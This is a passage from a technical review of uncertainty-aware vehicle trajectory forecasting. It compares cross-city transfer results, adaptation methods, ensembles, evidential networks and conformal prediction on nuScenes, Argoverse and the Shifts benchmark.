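| Pretrained CoverNet | 4.78 | 6.65 | 3.41 | 4.09 |
| SNGP without prior | 4.62 | 5.38 | 3.32 | 3.65 |
| SNGP with drivability prior | 4.50 | 5.36 | 3.26 | 3.65 |
| **Singapore** | | | | |
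| CoverNet | 5.33 | 5.69 | 3.69 | 3.88 |
| Pretrained CoverNet | 5.47 | 5.63 | 3.49 | 3.70 |
| SNGP without prior | 4.48 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.58 |
| SNGP with drivability prior | 4.43 | 4.82 | 3.31 | 3.52 |

Every model predicts less accurately when it is trained in the other city, and the decline is larger when the test city is Boston. In Boston, the SNGP with drivability prior has a 19 per cent higher minADE₁ when trained in Singapore than when trained locally, and the typical probability it assigns to the correct anchor falls from 1/26 to 1/38. In Singapore, training on Boston data lowers that probability from 1/27 to 1/34.

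In the unfamiliar city, the SNGP without prior has a lower NLL than CoverNet, by 0.28 in Boston and 0.30 in Singapore. The gap is almost the same when both models are trained in the test city (0.25 and 0.31). A distance-aware output layer should help most on unfamiliar inputs, but these results instead fit the simpler explanation that the SNGP design reduces overfitting everywhere.

The drivability prior adds little. It lowers the SNGP's NLL by 0.06 when the model is trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, and leaves it unchanged in the other direction. The claim by Schlauch and colleagues that their model with the prior consistently generalises better to new locations holds against CoverNet but not against the SNGP without the prior. They suggest that drivability knowledge may be less useful when it comes from Singapore, where every model's predictions leave the road more often.

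Contrary to the paper's text, its table shows that the pretrained CoverNet does better than plain CoverNet in both test cities when both models train in Boston. The pretrained model fails after training in Singapore, with its error in Boston reaching 6.65 metres.

### Palo Alto and Miami

On Argoverse 2, Schlauch and colleagues trained in Palo Alto or in Miami and tested both at home and in the other five cities together:

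| Training city and model | minADE₁ (m), home | minADE₁ (m), other cities | NLL, home | NLL, other cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Palo Alto** | | | | |
| CoverNet | 4.94 | 5.02 | 3.45 | 3.65 |
| Pretrained CoverNet | 4.91 | 5.33 | 3.27 | 3.63 |
| SNGP without prior | 4.23 | 4.55 | 3.11 | 3.37 |
| SNGP with drivability prior | 4.23 | 4.57 | 3.06 | 3.35 |
| **Miami** | | | | |
| CoverNet | 4.02 | 4.29 | 3.45 | 3.47 |
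| Pretrained CoverNet | 3.91 | 4.31 | 2.94 | 3.10 |
| SNGP without prior | 3.88 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| SNGP with drivability prior | 3.88 | 4.17 | 2.99 | 3.09 |

No model trained only on the other five cities, so the home and away columns can't be compared as the Boston and Singapore results can. The two away tests are similar, though, because Austin, Pittsburgh, Dearborn and Washington supply 72 per cent of the samples outside Palo Alto and 92 per cent of those outside Miami. In these tests, the SNGP with drivability prior has an NLL 0.26 lower after training in Miami than after training in Palo Alto.

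The drivability prior again helps little. For models trained in either city, it lowers NLL by 0.02 in the other cities and makes minADE₁ slightly worse. With Miami's larger training set, the pretrained CoverNet roughly matches the SNGPs on NLL in the other cities and ranks the anchors better (an RNK of 10.6, against 12.7 for the SNGP with the drivability prior). CoverNet's NLL of 3.45 in Miami looks odd, because the same model scored 3.07 when trained on a similar number of samples from all six cities. Its large deficit in Miami may therefore come from a misprint.

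### How much of the loss comes from sample size?

Boston supplies more training samples than Singapore, so a model trained in Singapore would probably be slightly worse even if the cities were alike. The tests on reduced data give a rough idea of how much. They used random samples from all the cities in each data set, and interpolating between their results gives the NLL to expect from a mixed training set of any size. For the SNGP with drivability prior:

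| Training city | Training samples | NLL in the new city or cities | Estimated NLL with a mixed set of that size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | 9,968 | 3.35 | 3.24 | 0.11 |
| Miami | 42,214 | 3.09 | 2.98 | 0.11 |
| Singapore | 12,557 | 3.65 | 3.28 | 0.37 |
| Boston | 19,629 | 3.52 | 3.23 | 0.29 |

On this estimate, sample size accounts for nearly all of the difference between Palo Alto and Miami. Each model also loses about 0.11 because its data come from a single city. When a model trained in Singapore is tested in Boston, sample size explains only about 0.05 of the 0.39 loss. In the other direction, the larger Boston training set should have helped, so the measured loss of 0.21 probably slightly underestimates the effect of changing cities.

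These figures are approximate. The mixed models were tested on somewhat different scenes, and a random sample from many cities covers more streets than an equally large sample from one city. But the penalty is about three times as high between Boston and Singapore as between American cities, a difference too large for the interpolation to explain.

### Causes that change together

Traffic keeps to the right in all six Argoverse 2 cities, so the larger drop in performance on nuScenes could come from the change in driving side, Singapore's curved junctions, or differences in how people drive. *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone, 2022) lists further differences between places, such as tuk-tuks in Thailand and the German rule that drivers in heavy traffic clear a lane for emergency vehicles. Because the nuScenes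 experiments compare only two cities, they can't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

In Singapore, 85.3 per cent of predictions stay on the road for an SNGP without prior trained there, and 83.3 per cent for one trained in Boston. In Boston, the share is 93.3 per cent for the model trained there and 90.4 per cent for the one trained in Singapore. The share depends more on the test city than on the training city, which is slight evidence that the network can recognise the edge of the road in a city it has never seen. If so, most of the extra error would come from choosing the wrong path or speed on the road. But the score counts the oncoming lane as drivable, so it would not penalise a model for expecting Singapore's drivers to keep right.

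Mirroring the Singapore images and recorded paths could isolate the effect of driving on the left, because it would turn left-hand traffic into right-hand traffic while preserving the shape of the streets. If a model trained in Boston did much better on the mirrored scenes than on the originals, the side of the road would be a major cause of its errors in Singapore. Separating the effect of street layout from that of driving habits is harder, because people drive differently on differently shaped streets. It would require comparing junctions of similar shape across several cities.

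Real deployment could also be harder than these tests. In every test, the models appear to use the same 415 anchors, which the algorithm picked from the training paths of both cities. A company with no recordings from Singapore would have to rely on anchors from Boston, and some manoeuvres in Singapore might be far from all of them.

Motorways provide a contrast, because they have no junctions and traffic keeps to one direction. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, trained their forecaster on one of two US motorways, I-80 and US-101, and tested it on the other. They report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives large misses more weight than an average distance does. For predictions five seconds ahead, the error was 3.21 metres when the forecaster was trained on I-80 and tested on US-101, and 3.18 metres with the roads swapped, compared with 3.81 and 3.77 metres for the older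 forecaster GaVa.

The results are nearly equal in the two directions, unlike on nuScenes. The forecaster used no map in these tests, so an unfamiliar road layout on a map could not have caused errors. SWIFT's error on the standard benchmark for this data set is 2.75 metres, but that benchmark has a different test set, and there is no result for training and testing on the same motorway. It is therefore unknown how much error the transfer adds. The experiment did not measure calibration.

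### SHIFT in a new city, and a mislabelled baseline

SHIFT has a minADE₁ of 4.48 metres when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, and 4.97 metres in the other direction. In their cross-city table, Manas and colleagues compare these results with two baselines, the SNGP with rule prior and a model labelled as the SNGP without rules.

The second label is almost certainly wrong. Of the 20 averages in its four rows, 18 equal those that Schlauch and colleagues published for the SNGP *with* drivability prior, and 17 of their 18 standard deviations match too. Separate training runs would not agree this closely. The other two averages, the NLL and RNK for training and testing in Boston, repeat the values for training and testing in Singapore, which looks like a copying error. The tables for full and reduced data use the correct figures for the SNGP without prior.

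With the 2024 results restored, the comparison has four steps:

| Model | Boston to Singapore: minADE₁ / NLL / RNK | Singapore to Boston: minADE₁ / NLL / RNK |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP without prior | 4.94 / 3.58 / 19.5 | 5.38 / 3.65 / 20.8 |
| SNGP with drivability prior | 4.82 / 3.52 / 18.4 | 5.36 / 3.65 / 21.6 |
| SNGP with rule prior | 4.65 / 3.46 / 18.0 | 5.17 / 3.60 / 19.3 |
| SHIFT | 4.48 / 3.47 / 16.6 | 4.97 / 3.54 / 17.6 |

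The correction mostly increases SHIFT's advantage. Its lead over the SNGP without prior from Boston to Singapore is 0.46 metres instead of the 0.34 implied by the published table, and its lead in NLL is 0.11 instead of 0.05. The exception is RNK from Singapore to Boston, where the correction reduces the gain from 4.0 places to 3.3.

The error also means that the gap in the table between the two published baselines measures what the stop rules add to drivability, rather than the effect of all four rules. Adding the stop rules lowers minADE₁ by 17 to 19 centimetres and NLL by about 0.05 in both transfer directions, more than the drivability prior achieves from Singapore to Boston.

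The noise term improves the top path in both directions, but its effect on the probabilities is inconsistent. From Boston to Singapore, SHIFT's NLL is 3.47, against 3.46 for the SNGP with rule prior. From Singapore to Boston, SHIFT's NLL is 0.06 lower than the SNGP's, although the standard deviation between runs is 0.04 to 0.05. The results may be mixed because the noise layer isn't distance-aware, so it has no mechanism for increasing uncertainty in an unfamiliar city.

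The results don't support Manas and colleagues' view that SHIFT gains more from Singapore to Boston than in the other direction because Singapore's more diverse data help a model to generalise. SHIFT's minADE₁ is about 4 per cent better than that of the SNGP with rule prior in both directions. SHIFT also does 16 per cent worse in Boston when trained in Singapore rather than Boston, but only 5 per cent worse in Singapore when trained in Boston rather than Singapore.

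### Does the model become less certain?

Neither paper reports ECE for a new city, so the rise in NLL could mean that the models have become overconfident or that they have correctly become less certain. The papers also don't show whether epistemic uncertainty rises there, which could be tested the way *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests its own method of detecting unfamiliar scenes. Its data include Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, which are absent from training, and its score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calculating it from the variance of an SNGP trained in Boston would show whether that variance distinguishes Singapore's scenes from Boston's. A high score would not show whether the model was reacting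 to traffic or only to the look of the map.

### Adapting with a few local samples

A forecaster trained in one city can keep learning in another, because a few seconds after each forecast the car can see where the other vehicles went and use those observations as labels. Ivanovic and colleagues use them to update only the last layer of Trajectron++, a forecaster from 2020.

Like an SNGP, their model gives the last-layer weights w a Gaussian distribution, with mean w̄ and covariance S. It predicts a road user's next step as Φw plus noise of covariance Σ_ε, where Φ contains the features that the network computes from the scene. After observing the actual step y, it updates the weights with the equations of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity:

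$$K=S\Phi^\top\left(\Phi S\Phi^\top+\Sigma_\varepsilon\right)^{-1},\qquad \bar w\leftarrow \bar w+K\,(y-\Phi\bar w),\qquad S\leftarrow S-K\Phi S$$

The gain K determines how far a prediction error moves the weights. Suppose a single weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the feature and the observed step both equal 1. If the noise variance is 0.25, the gain is 0.8, so the mean moves to 0.8 and the variance drops to 0.2. If the noise variance is 4, the mean moves only to 0.2 and the variance drops only to 0.8. The network predicts the noise variance from the scene, so one driver's choice at an unpredictable junction moves the weights only a little. Before each update, the filter also adds a little variance so that the weights can keep changing.

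During training, Ivanovic and colleagues run the updates on recorded sequences and adjust the whole network to make the resulting predictions more probable. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model learns features that make later learning fast. The method can adapt offline, from a small local data set, or online, from the recent motion of the road user it is predicting.

In the vehicle test, the model was trained on nuScenes and adapted to data that Lyft recorded in Palo Alto. After about 200 local samples, updating the last layer gave a lower NLL than fine-tuning the whole network by gradient descent. Last-layer updates also steadily improved calibration, measured here by an ECE that compares the stated probability of a region with how often the true position falls inside it. Fine-tuning alone changed calibration unpredictably, but 100 last-layer updates followed by fine-tuning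 worked better than either method by itself.

In a test on pedestrians, the fine-tuned model was well calibrated at first but became less so as it overfitted the local data, which shows why calibration needs checking during adaptation. The model with last-layer updates stayed calibrated. During online adaptation, last-layer updates cut the median displacement error by more than 90 per cent in the time fine-tuning took to cut it by 40 per cent.

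In the vehicle test, much more than the city changes. nuScenes has two positions per second and Lyft's data have ten, and only Lyft's maps mark lanes through intersections. In an example from Ivanovic and colleagues, the model at first predicts paths that are too long because the time step is different, and half a second of observation largely corrects the error. Resampling the data would have removed that error without any learning, so the result doesn't show how well the method adapts to local driving habits.

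The update also uses only errors in predicting the next step, for which the equations are exact. In Lyft's data, one step lasts a tenth of a second. Errors over such a short time can be used to learn a good deal about speed and acceleration, but probably very little about which exit a driver will take six seconds later. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, the last layer can't recover features of the new city that they fail to detect.

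The informative priors of Schlauch and colleagues could serve a similar purpose. The posterior from training in Boston could become the prior for a short third stage of training on a few paths from Singapore. The maps could help even earlier, since an operator can label drivable anchors in a new city before recording any traffic there. Neither of the two cross-city studies on nuScenes tests this kind of adaptation.

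More recent methods differ mainly in how much they change the model. *TransferTraj* (2025), which covers several vehicle trajectory tasks, fine-tunes on 5,000 trajectories from the new region. The competing models also improved considerably with that much local data. *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged. Its forecaster receives examples of similar motion from the new scene along with the path it has to continue, much like a language model given examples in its prompt. However, its winner-takes-all training does not reward calibrated probabilities. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends adaptation during use to systems that learn perception and planning together.

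## Ensembles and evidential networks tested on unfamiliar scenes

A car in a new city has to drive before it has collected enough local data to adapt, so it needs a signal for when its forecasts are unreliable. An SNGP uses the variance of its output layer. Ensembles use the disagreement between several networks, and evidential networks use an estimate of how much of the training data resembles the current scene.

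### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Their forecasts tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and can diverge elsewhere. Dropout sampling produces a similar set of forecasts from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units, called a mask, at each training step. If it stays on after training, each mask gives a slightly different forecast.

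With anchors, the entropy decomposition needs only the networks' lists of probabilities. Most newer forecasters output continuous distributions instead, and the entropy of an average of these has no simple formula. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the endpoints that each of the M networks predicts. They then draw N′ points from each mixture and compute

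$$\text{total}\approx-\frac{1}{MN'}\sum_{n=1}^{MN'}\log\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{m}p_m(y_n)\Bigr),\qquad \text{aleatoric}\approx-\frac{1}{MN'}\sum_{m}\sum_{n=1}^{N'}\log p_m(y_n^m)$$

The first sum runs over all the pooled points, and the second scores each network only on its own points. Their difference is the epistemic estimate.

Suppose two networks each predict a car's endpoint along a line with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The epistemic estimate is 0 nats if their forecasts coincide, 0.34 if the centres are 2 metres apart, and 0.69 if they are 10 metres apart. It is still 0.69 at 100 metres, because the estimate can't exceed ln M, where M is the number of networks. Distelzweig and colleagues use three networks, which raises the limit to 1.10, but large disagreements still get nearly the same estimate as much larger ones.

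They tested three forecasters on nuScenes: PGP, LAformer and LaPred. The table gives minADE₅ in metres, followed by the correlation between total uncertainty and that error:

| Forecaster | Deep ensemble of three | Three dropout masks | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 1.22 / 0.35 | 1.26 / 0.31 | 1.28 / 0.27 |
| LAformer | 1.20 / 0.39 | 1.28 / 0.37 | 1.51 / 0.26 |
| LaPred | 1.34 / 0.27 | 1.39 / 0.21 | 1.53 / 0.15 |
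| One of each | 1.22 / 0.38 | – | – |

Deep ensembles did best on both measures, but even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in error. In the mixed ensemble, adding epistemic uncertainty to aleatoric uncertainty raises the correlation only from 0.36 to 0.38. The ensembles were more accurate than single networks partly because they picked five paths to minimise expected error, whereas the single networks returned their five most likely paths.

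To simulate unfamiliar scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues corrupted the nuScenes inputs. They reversed or shuffled the target vehicle's history, blanked half of every vehicle's history, or deleted three quarters of the lanes. Errors rose in every case, but always less for the mixed ensemble than for its members alone. The correlation between uncertainty and error mostly fell, so the uncertainty estimates became less informative when larger errors made them more important.

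The mixed ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose when scenes were corrupted, and its median exceeded the upper quartile for the original scenes under every corruption except blanked histories. Aleatoric uncertainty rose too, which isn't necessarily a failure of the method, because removing most lanes from the input makes the future harder to predict however much data the model has seen. But these corruptions imitate faulty perception. In a new city, the network receives complete, plausible inputs, which may be harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

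### Real cities and weather in the Shifts benchmark

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with real changes of place and weather. Its vehicle-motion part contains 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. Models use five seconds of motion to predict the next five.

| Part of the benchmark | Places | Rain, sleet or snow | Scenes |
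|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | no | 388,406 |
| Development, familiar | Moscow | no | 27,036 |
| Development, unfamiliar | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis | included | 9,569 |
| Evaluation, familiar | Moscow | no | 26,865 |
| Evaluation, unfamiliar | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | included | 9,939 |

Malinin and colleagues argue that a forecaster's uncertainty should be high where its error is large, not in every scene from a new city, because some of those scenes are easy and some Moscow scenes are hard. They measure this with a retention curve, which starts at the average error over all cases. The curve then tracks how that average falls as the cases go one by one, most uncertain first, to an imaginary expert who makes no errors.

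For example, four forecasts with errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8 metres have an average error of 3 metres. If the last one has the highest uncertainty, it is handed off first and its error counts as zero, which reduces the average to 1 metre. If one of the 1-metre errors has the highest uncertainty instead, the average falls only to 2.75 metres. The area under the curve, R-AUC, summarises the result, and lower is better. Handing off cases at random gives an area of about half the initial error. R-AUC can therefore fall because the forecasts improve or because the uncertainties rank them more accurately by error. The uncertainties affect R-AUC only through this ranking, so, like RNK, it does not measure calibration.

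The baselines were a simple recurrent network trained by behavioural cloning (imitating recorded trajectories) and a more flexible deep imitative model. The errors below are averages over the predicted paths, weighted by confidence, on the whole evaluation set:

| Model | Weighted error (m) | R-AUC | R-AUC as a share of random handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one network | 1.164 | 0.293 | 50% |
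| Behavioural cloning, five networks | 1.082 | 0.258 | 48% |
| Deep imitative model, one network | 1.618 | 0.458 | 57% |
| Deep imitative model, five networks | 1.490 | 0.411 | 55% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that even one network's uncertainty roughly halves the area. Using five networks improves the order only slightly, and most of the reduction in R-AUC comes from more accurate forecasts. Ensembling also didn't make the models degrade less in new places. For behavioural cloning, minADE was 31 per cent higher in the unfamiliar scenes than in Moscow, with either one network or five. No model was trained in Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor, so harder traffic may explain part of that gap.

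Malinin and colleagues point out a flaw in the confidence-weighted error. A model can minimise it by placing every path at the middle of the possible outcomes, which at a T-junction means driving straight ahead between left and right. In their example, outcomes cluster around −10 and 10, and two correct paths score 201.5 while two paths at 0 score 101.5. These figures match squared distances, but the metric is defined with plain distances, which would give about 10.4 and 10.0, so the flaw is real but smaller than the example suggests. Because of this flaw, they also report a likelihood score, under which the correct paths do far better.

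Dropout did surprisingly well on that likelihood score. A single behavioural-cloning network with dropout had an R-AUC of 10.22, compared with 10.57 for five separately trained networks and 12.91 for one network without dropout. This conflicts with the advantage of deep ensembles on nuScenes. Malinin and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, so the gap between 10.22 and 10.57 may be chance.

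None of the baselines distinguished the new cities from Moscow much better than chance. AUROC was between 47 and 55 per cent across all the versions tested, where guessing gives 50. Malinin and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is large everywhere and hides the difference. The choice of score may also contribute, because the main one averages the networks' log-likelihoods, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the benchmark's separate weather-forecasting task, measures of disagreement detected unfamiliar data with an AUROC of 78 to 84 per cent, against 66 to 67 for total uncertainty, although total uncertainty was better at finding errors. Disagreement may not be enough for traffic, however, since a second score for vehicle motion, which subtracted the spread between the networks from their average, reached at most 55 per cent.

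### Training uncertainty to follow error

Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a forecaster for being uncertain when its error is large. Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, added a loss that does. It sorts forecasts into four groups according to whether the error is low (L) or high (H) and whether the model is certain (C) or uncertain (U):

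$$L_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{n_{LC}+n_{HU}}{n_{LC}+n_{LU}+n_{HC}+n_{HU}}$$

If 60 of 100 forecasts are accurate and certain, and 20 are inaccurate and uncertain, these two groups make up a fraction of 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. Counts have no useful gradient, so training uses smooth weights based on the error and the log-likelihood instead. Kose and colleagues examine the errors and log-likelihoods after the first few rounds of training, then tune the two thresholds by grid search. On Shifts, an error below 1.6 metres counts as low.

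The plain version of this loss improved R-AUC but raised the behavioural-cloning model's weighted error from 1.481 to 1.880 metres. Kose and colleagues call the increase slight, but it is 27 per cent. A model can align its uncertainty with its error by making bad forecasts and admitting it. They corrected this by giving accurate, certain forecasts three times the weight:

| Model | Weighted error (m), before / after | R-AUC, before / after |
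|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.481 / 1.456 | 0.416 / 0.330 |
| Deep imitative model | 1.472 / 1.403 | 0.411 / 0.323 |

The behavioural-cloning result is unconvincing because the starting model was weak. The mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases in the averages suggests that these tests used the Shifts development set. On that set, Malinin and colleagues report an error of 1.107 and an R-AUC of 0.268 for the same kind of model without the added loss, both better than the scores of the model with it. For the deep imitative model, they report 1.530 and 0.419, close to the starting values in the table, so that improvement is more credible.

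The benefit carried over to the unfamiliar scenes, where the correlation between the deep imitative model's uncertainty and its error rose from 0.52 to 0.62, about as much as in Moscow. The loss adds no computation after training and can be combined with an ensemble. With behavioural cloning, an ensemble of three reduced R-AUC from 0.416 to 0.384, the loss alone reduced it to 0.330, and the two together reduced it to 0.308. However, the loss doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since a large error raises the target whether the driver was unpredictable or the scene was new.

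Recording rates and map conventions can differ between data sets, as well as the city. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a study of uncertainty under this broader change, *Uncertainty Estimation for Cross-Dataset Performance in Trajectory Prediction*, by Gilles and colleagues (2022).

### Counting the evidence for a forecast

An evidential network expresses its uncertainty as a distribution over the probabilities themselves. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, built one on CoverNet with 64 anchors. For each anchor c, the network outputs a number α_c, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities:

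$$\alpha_c=1+N_c\,r(z\mid c),\qquad p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$$

N_c is the number of training examples whose correct anchor was c, z is a short summary of the scene, and r is the density of those examples around z. The total α₀ measures the amount of evidence. With two outcomes, α values of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give each outcome a probability of 0.5, but the second forecast is based on a hundred times as much evidence.

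Suppose anchor c was correct in 500 training examples and the other 63 anchors have no examples near the scene. If the density for c is 2, then α_c is 1,001 and the anchor's probability is 0.94. If the density is 0.01, α_c is 6 and the probability drops to 0.09. Far from all training examples, every α approaches 1, so each anchor's probability approaches 1/64. An SNGP also approaches a uniform forecast there.

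The network represents the density with a normalising flow, a model whose density always integrates to one. Raising the density around the training scenes therefore lowers it elsewhere, so the network needs no examples of unfamiliar scenes in training. But if an unfamiliar junction has the same summary z as a familiar one, the density will be high and the evidence misleading. Spectral normalisation in SNGP is meant to prevent this problem, called feature collapse. Itkina and Kochenderfer instead train decoders to reconstruct the input from the network's internal features, which discourages the network from discarding details.

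They also divide the summary into three parts, for the vehicle's own motion, the road layout and the surrounding traffic. Each part has its own α values, so an engineer can see which part is unfamiliar. But the final forecast averages the three sets, which can hide an unfamiliar part. If the α values in each part total 1,064 in a familiar scene, and an unfamiliar road layout lowers its own total to the minimum of 64, the average total falls only to 731. A planner would do better to check the three totals separately.

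Itkina and Kochenderfer used nuScenes to test two kinds of change between training and test data. In the first, the network trained on vehicles that had moved less than 10 metres in the past second and was tested on faster ones. In the second, it trained on Singapore scenes without roundabouts or big streets and was tested on Boston scenes whose descriptions mention a roundabout. The second test is close to location transfer, but it changes the city, the side of the road and the type of junction at once, and some of its scenes show straight roads. The comparison included CoverNet and ensembles of five and ten models. Ensembles forecast familiar scenes most accurately, but Itkina and Kochenderfer report that their network estimated uncertainty better than the baselines.

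In 2024, Distelzweig and colleagues objected that the method needs a fixed set of anchors, which leading forecasting models no longer use. Marvi and colleagues returned to evidential estimates in 2025 with *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*.

### Testing the model on motion it has already seen

The clearest advance on the Shifts benchmark since then is in *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which detects unfamiliar scenes. A car can't measure its forecasting error until the future arrives, so the method adds a second decoder that predicts the second half of the observed motion from the first half, where the error can be measured immediately. The original encoder stays frozen, so the main forecasts don't change.

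The obvious score for unfamiliarity is the second decoder's loss, but on Shifts its AUROC was only 51 per cent. The method uses the gradient of that loss instead. If h is the input to the decoder's last layer, the score is

$$S=\bigl\lVert\nabla_h\bigl(-\log p(\text{second half}\mid\text{first half})\bigr)\bigr\rVert_2$$

which measures how steeply the loss changes with h. This reached 71.0 per cent. The best earlier method fits a Gaussian mixture to the encoder's features and reached 56.8 per cent with the same pretrained forecaster.

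The researchers explain that unfamiliar scenes would require a larger change in the network's internal representation, but the score could also be higher because the forecast is sharper. For a single Gaussian forecast with standard deviation σ and error e, the loss is e²/2σ² + ln σ, apart from a constant, and its gradient with respect to the predicted mean has size |e|/σ². If σ and e are both 1 metre, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. If both are 0.1 metres, the loss is −1.8 and the gradient is 10, although the error is still one standard deviation. High scores could therefore partly reflect places where vehicles move slowly or steadily. The paper doesn't test whether high scores on Shifts go with large forecasting errors, which by Malinin and colleagues' argument is what matters most.

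A second experiment removed certain manoeuvres from the training data of Argoverse 1, the predecessor of Argoverse 2, and used them as the unfamiliar cases:

| Removed from training | Best older method, AUROC | Gradient score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Fast driving | 70.8% | 79.2% |

Here the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts. The researchers attribute this to poor convergence after removing so much data, and report more variation between runs. If a high score is taken to mean an unfamiliar scene, a reversed relationship would give an AUROC below 50 per cent, so the figures in the table presumably depend on knowing the direction in advance, which a car on the road would not.

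The method did best at predicting a driving program's collisions one second ahead in a simulator. At intersections it reached 96.1 per cent, compared with 67.9 for the best alternative, and at roundabouts 95.8 compared with 91.1. Computing the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds. But the simulated traffic is much simpler than Tel Aviv's, and an impending collision is probably easier to recognise than a new city.

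An AUROC of 71 per cent means that the familiar scene gets the higher score in 29 of 100 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar scene. The score is therefore too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding when a car should stop or call for help. It may be good enough for selecting unfamiliar recordings to annotate and add to the next round of training, another use that Wang and colleagues describe, because a false alarm would waste only some annotation time.

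### How the methods compare with an SNGP

| Method | Computation per forecast | Change to the forecaster | Evidence in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | One pass per network | None, but several networks to train | More accurate than one network; recognises new cities barely better than chance |
| Dropout sampling | One pass per mask | Dropout stays on after training | Much the same on Shifts; weaker than deep ensembles on nuScenes |
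| Error-aligned loss | One pass | Extra training loss | Uncertainty follows error more closely in new cities |
| Evidential network | One pass | New output stage, decoders and fixed anchors | Better estimates than ensembles, according to its developers |
| Gradient score | A second encoder pass and one gradient | None, but an added decoder | AUROC of 71% on Shifts; direction reversed on Argoverse |
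| SNGP | One pass | Spectral normalisation and a new output layer | Better NLL than CoverNet in a new city; detection untested |

None of these studies tests an SNGP. Kose and colleagues cite it as a method for estimating uncertainty that their loss could complement, but they don't try the combination. Schlauch and colleagues don't test an ensemble, so the nearest comparison of the two methods is the one Liu and colleagues made on photographs.

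A direct comparison for driving would require little new development. Itkina and Kochenderfer, like Schlauch and colleagues, build on CoverNet, use nuScenes, and give the network one second of history. Their published scores aren't comparable because one network chooses among 64 anchors and the other among 415. But researchers could train an SNGP with 64 anchors on the same Singapore scenes as the evidential network and the ensembles, and test it on the same Boston roundabouts. Reporting NLL, ECE and retention curves would show which method is best calibrated there and which best identifies its own errors.

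## Conformal prediction: regions with a stated coverage

SNGPs, ensembles and evidential networks all estimate uncertainty, but none guarantees how often the true path will agree with the estimate. Conformal prediction can add this guarantee to any forecaster. It draws regions that contain the true position at a chosen rate, called the coverage, such as 90 per cent.

### From held-out errors to a region

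The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside K scenes that the forecaster did not train on. These are the calibration set.
2. Score the forecast for each scene, with a higher score for a worse forecast. The usual score is the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions at a given time.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank j, where δ is the accepted rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up:

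$$j=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

4. Draw a disc around each new forecast, with that score as its radius.

Suppose the errors in ten calibration scenes are 1.0, 1.5, 2.2, 2.8, 3.1, 3.9, 4.6, 5.8, 7.5 and 12.0 metres. For 90 per cent coverage, 11 × 0.9 is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the radius is the tenth smallest error, 12.0 metres. If we sort a new error together with the ten old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places. It therefore has a 10 in 11 chance, or 91 per cent, of being no larger than 12.0 metres. A radius of 7.5 metres would cover nine of the ten calibration scenes, but it would have only a 9 in 11 chance, or 82 per cent, of covering a new one.

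With fewer than nine calibration scenes, the rank is higher than K, so no finite radius guarantees 90 per cent coverage. Guaranteeing 99 per cent coverage requires at least 99 scenes.

This argument assumes nothing about the forecaster or the shape of the error distribution. A poor forecaster gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger discs. The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scenes is equally likely. Scenes drawn at random from one pool meet this condition, but it generally fails in a new city, where errors may be systematically larger, making the new error more likely to be the largest than it would be under exchangeability.

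### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee applies to the average coverage over all scenes. If 80 per cent of scenes are on straight roads with 97 per cent coverage, and 20 per cent are at junctions with 62 per cent coverage, the average is still 90 per cent. One remedy is to fit a separate region to each type of road scene.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. If the calibration scenes happen to be easy, the radius used for every later forecast will be too small. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a Beta distribution to calculate the coverage that a calibration set will reach with a chosen confidence. For the ten scenes above, the average coverage is 91 per cent, but one calibration set in 20 would give less than 74 per cent. With 1,000 scenes, the standard deviation of the coverage is only about one percentage point.

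### A 27-metre radius on nuScenes

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) shows how large these regions can be for city traffic. Its forecaster, which has no neural network, takes two seconds of a vehicle's motion from nuScenes and assumes that the vehicle will keep its speed and heading for the next six. Over 49,787 recorded trajectories, the median error at six seconds is 9.4 metres and the 90th percentile is 23.8 metres.

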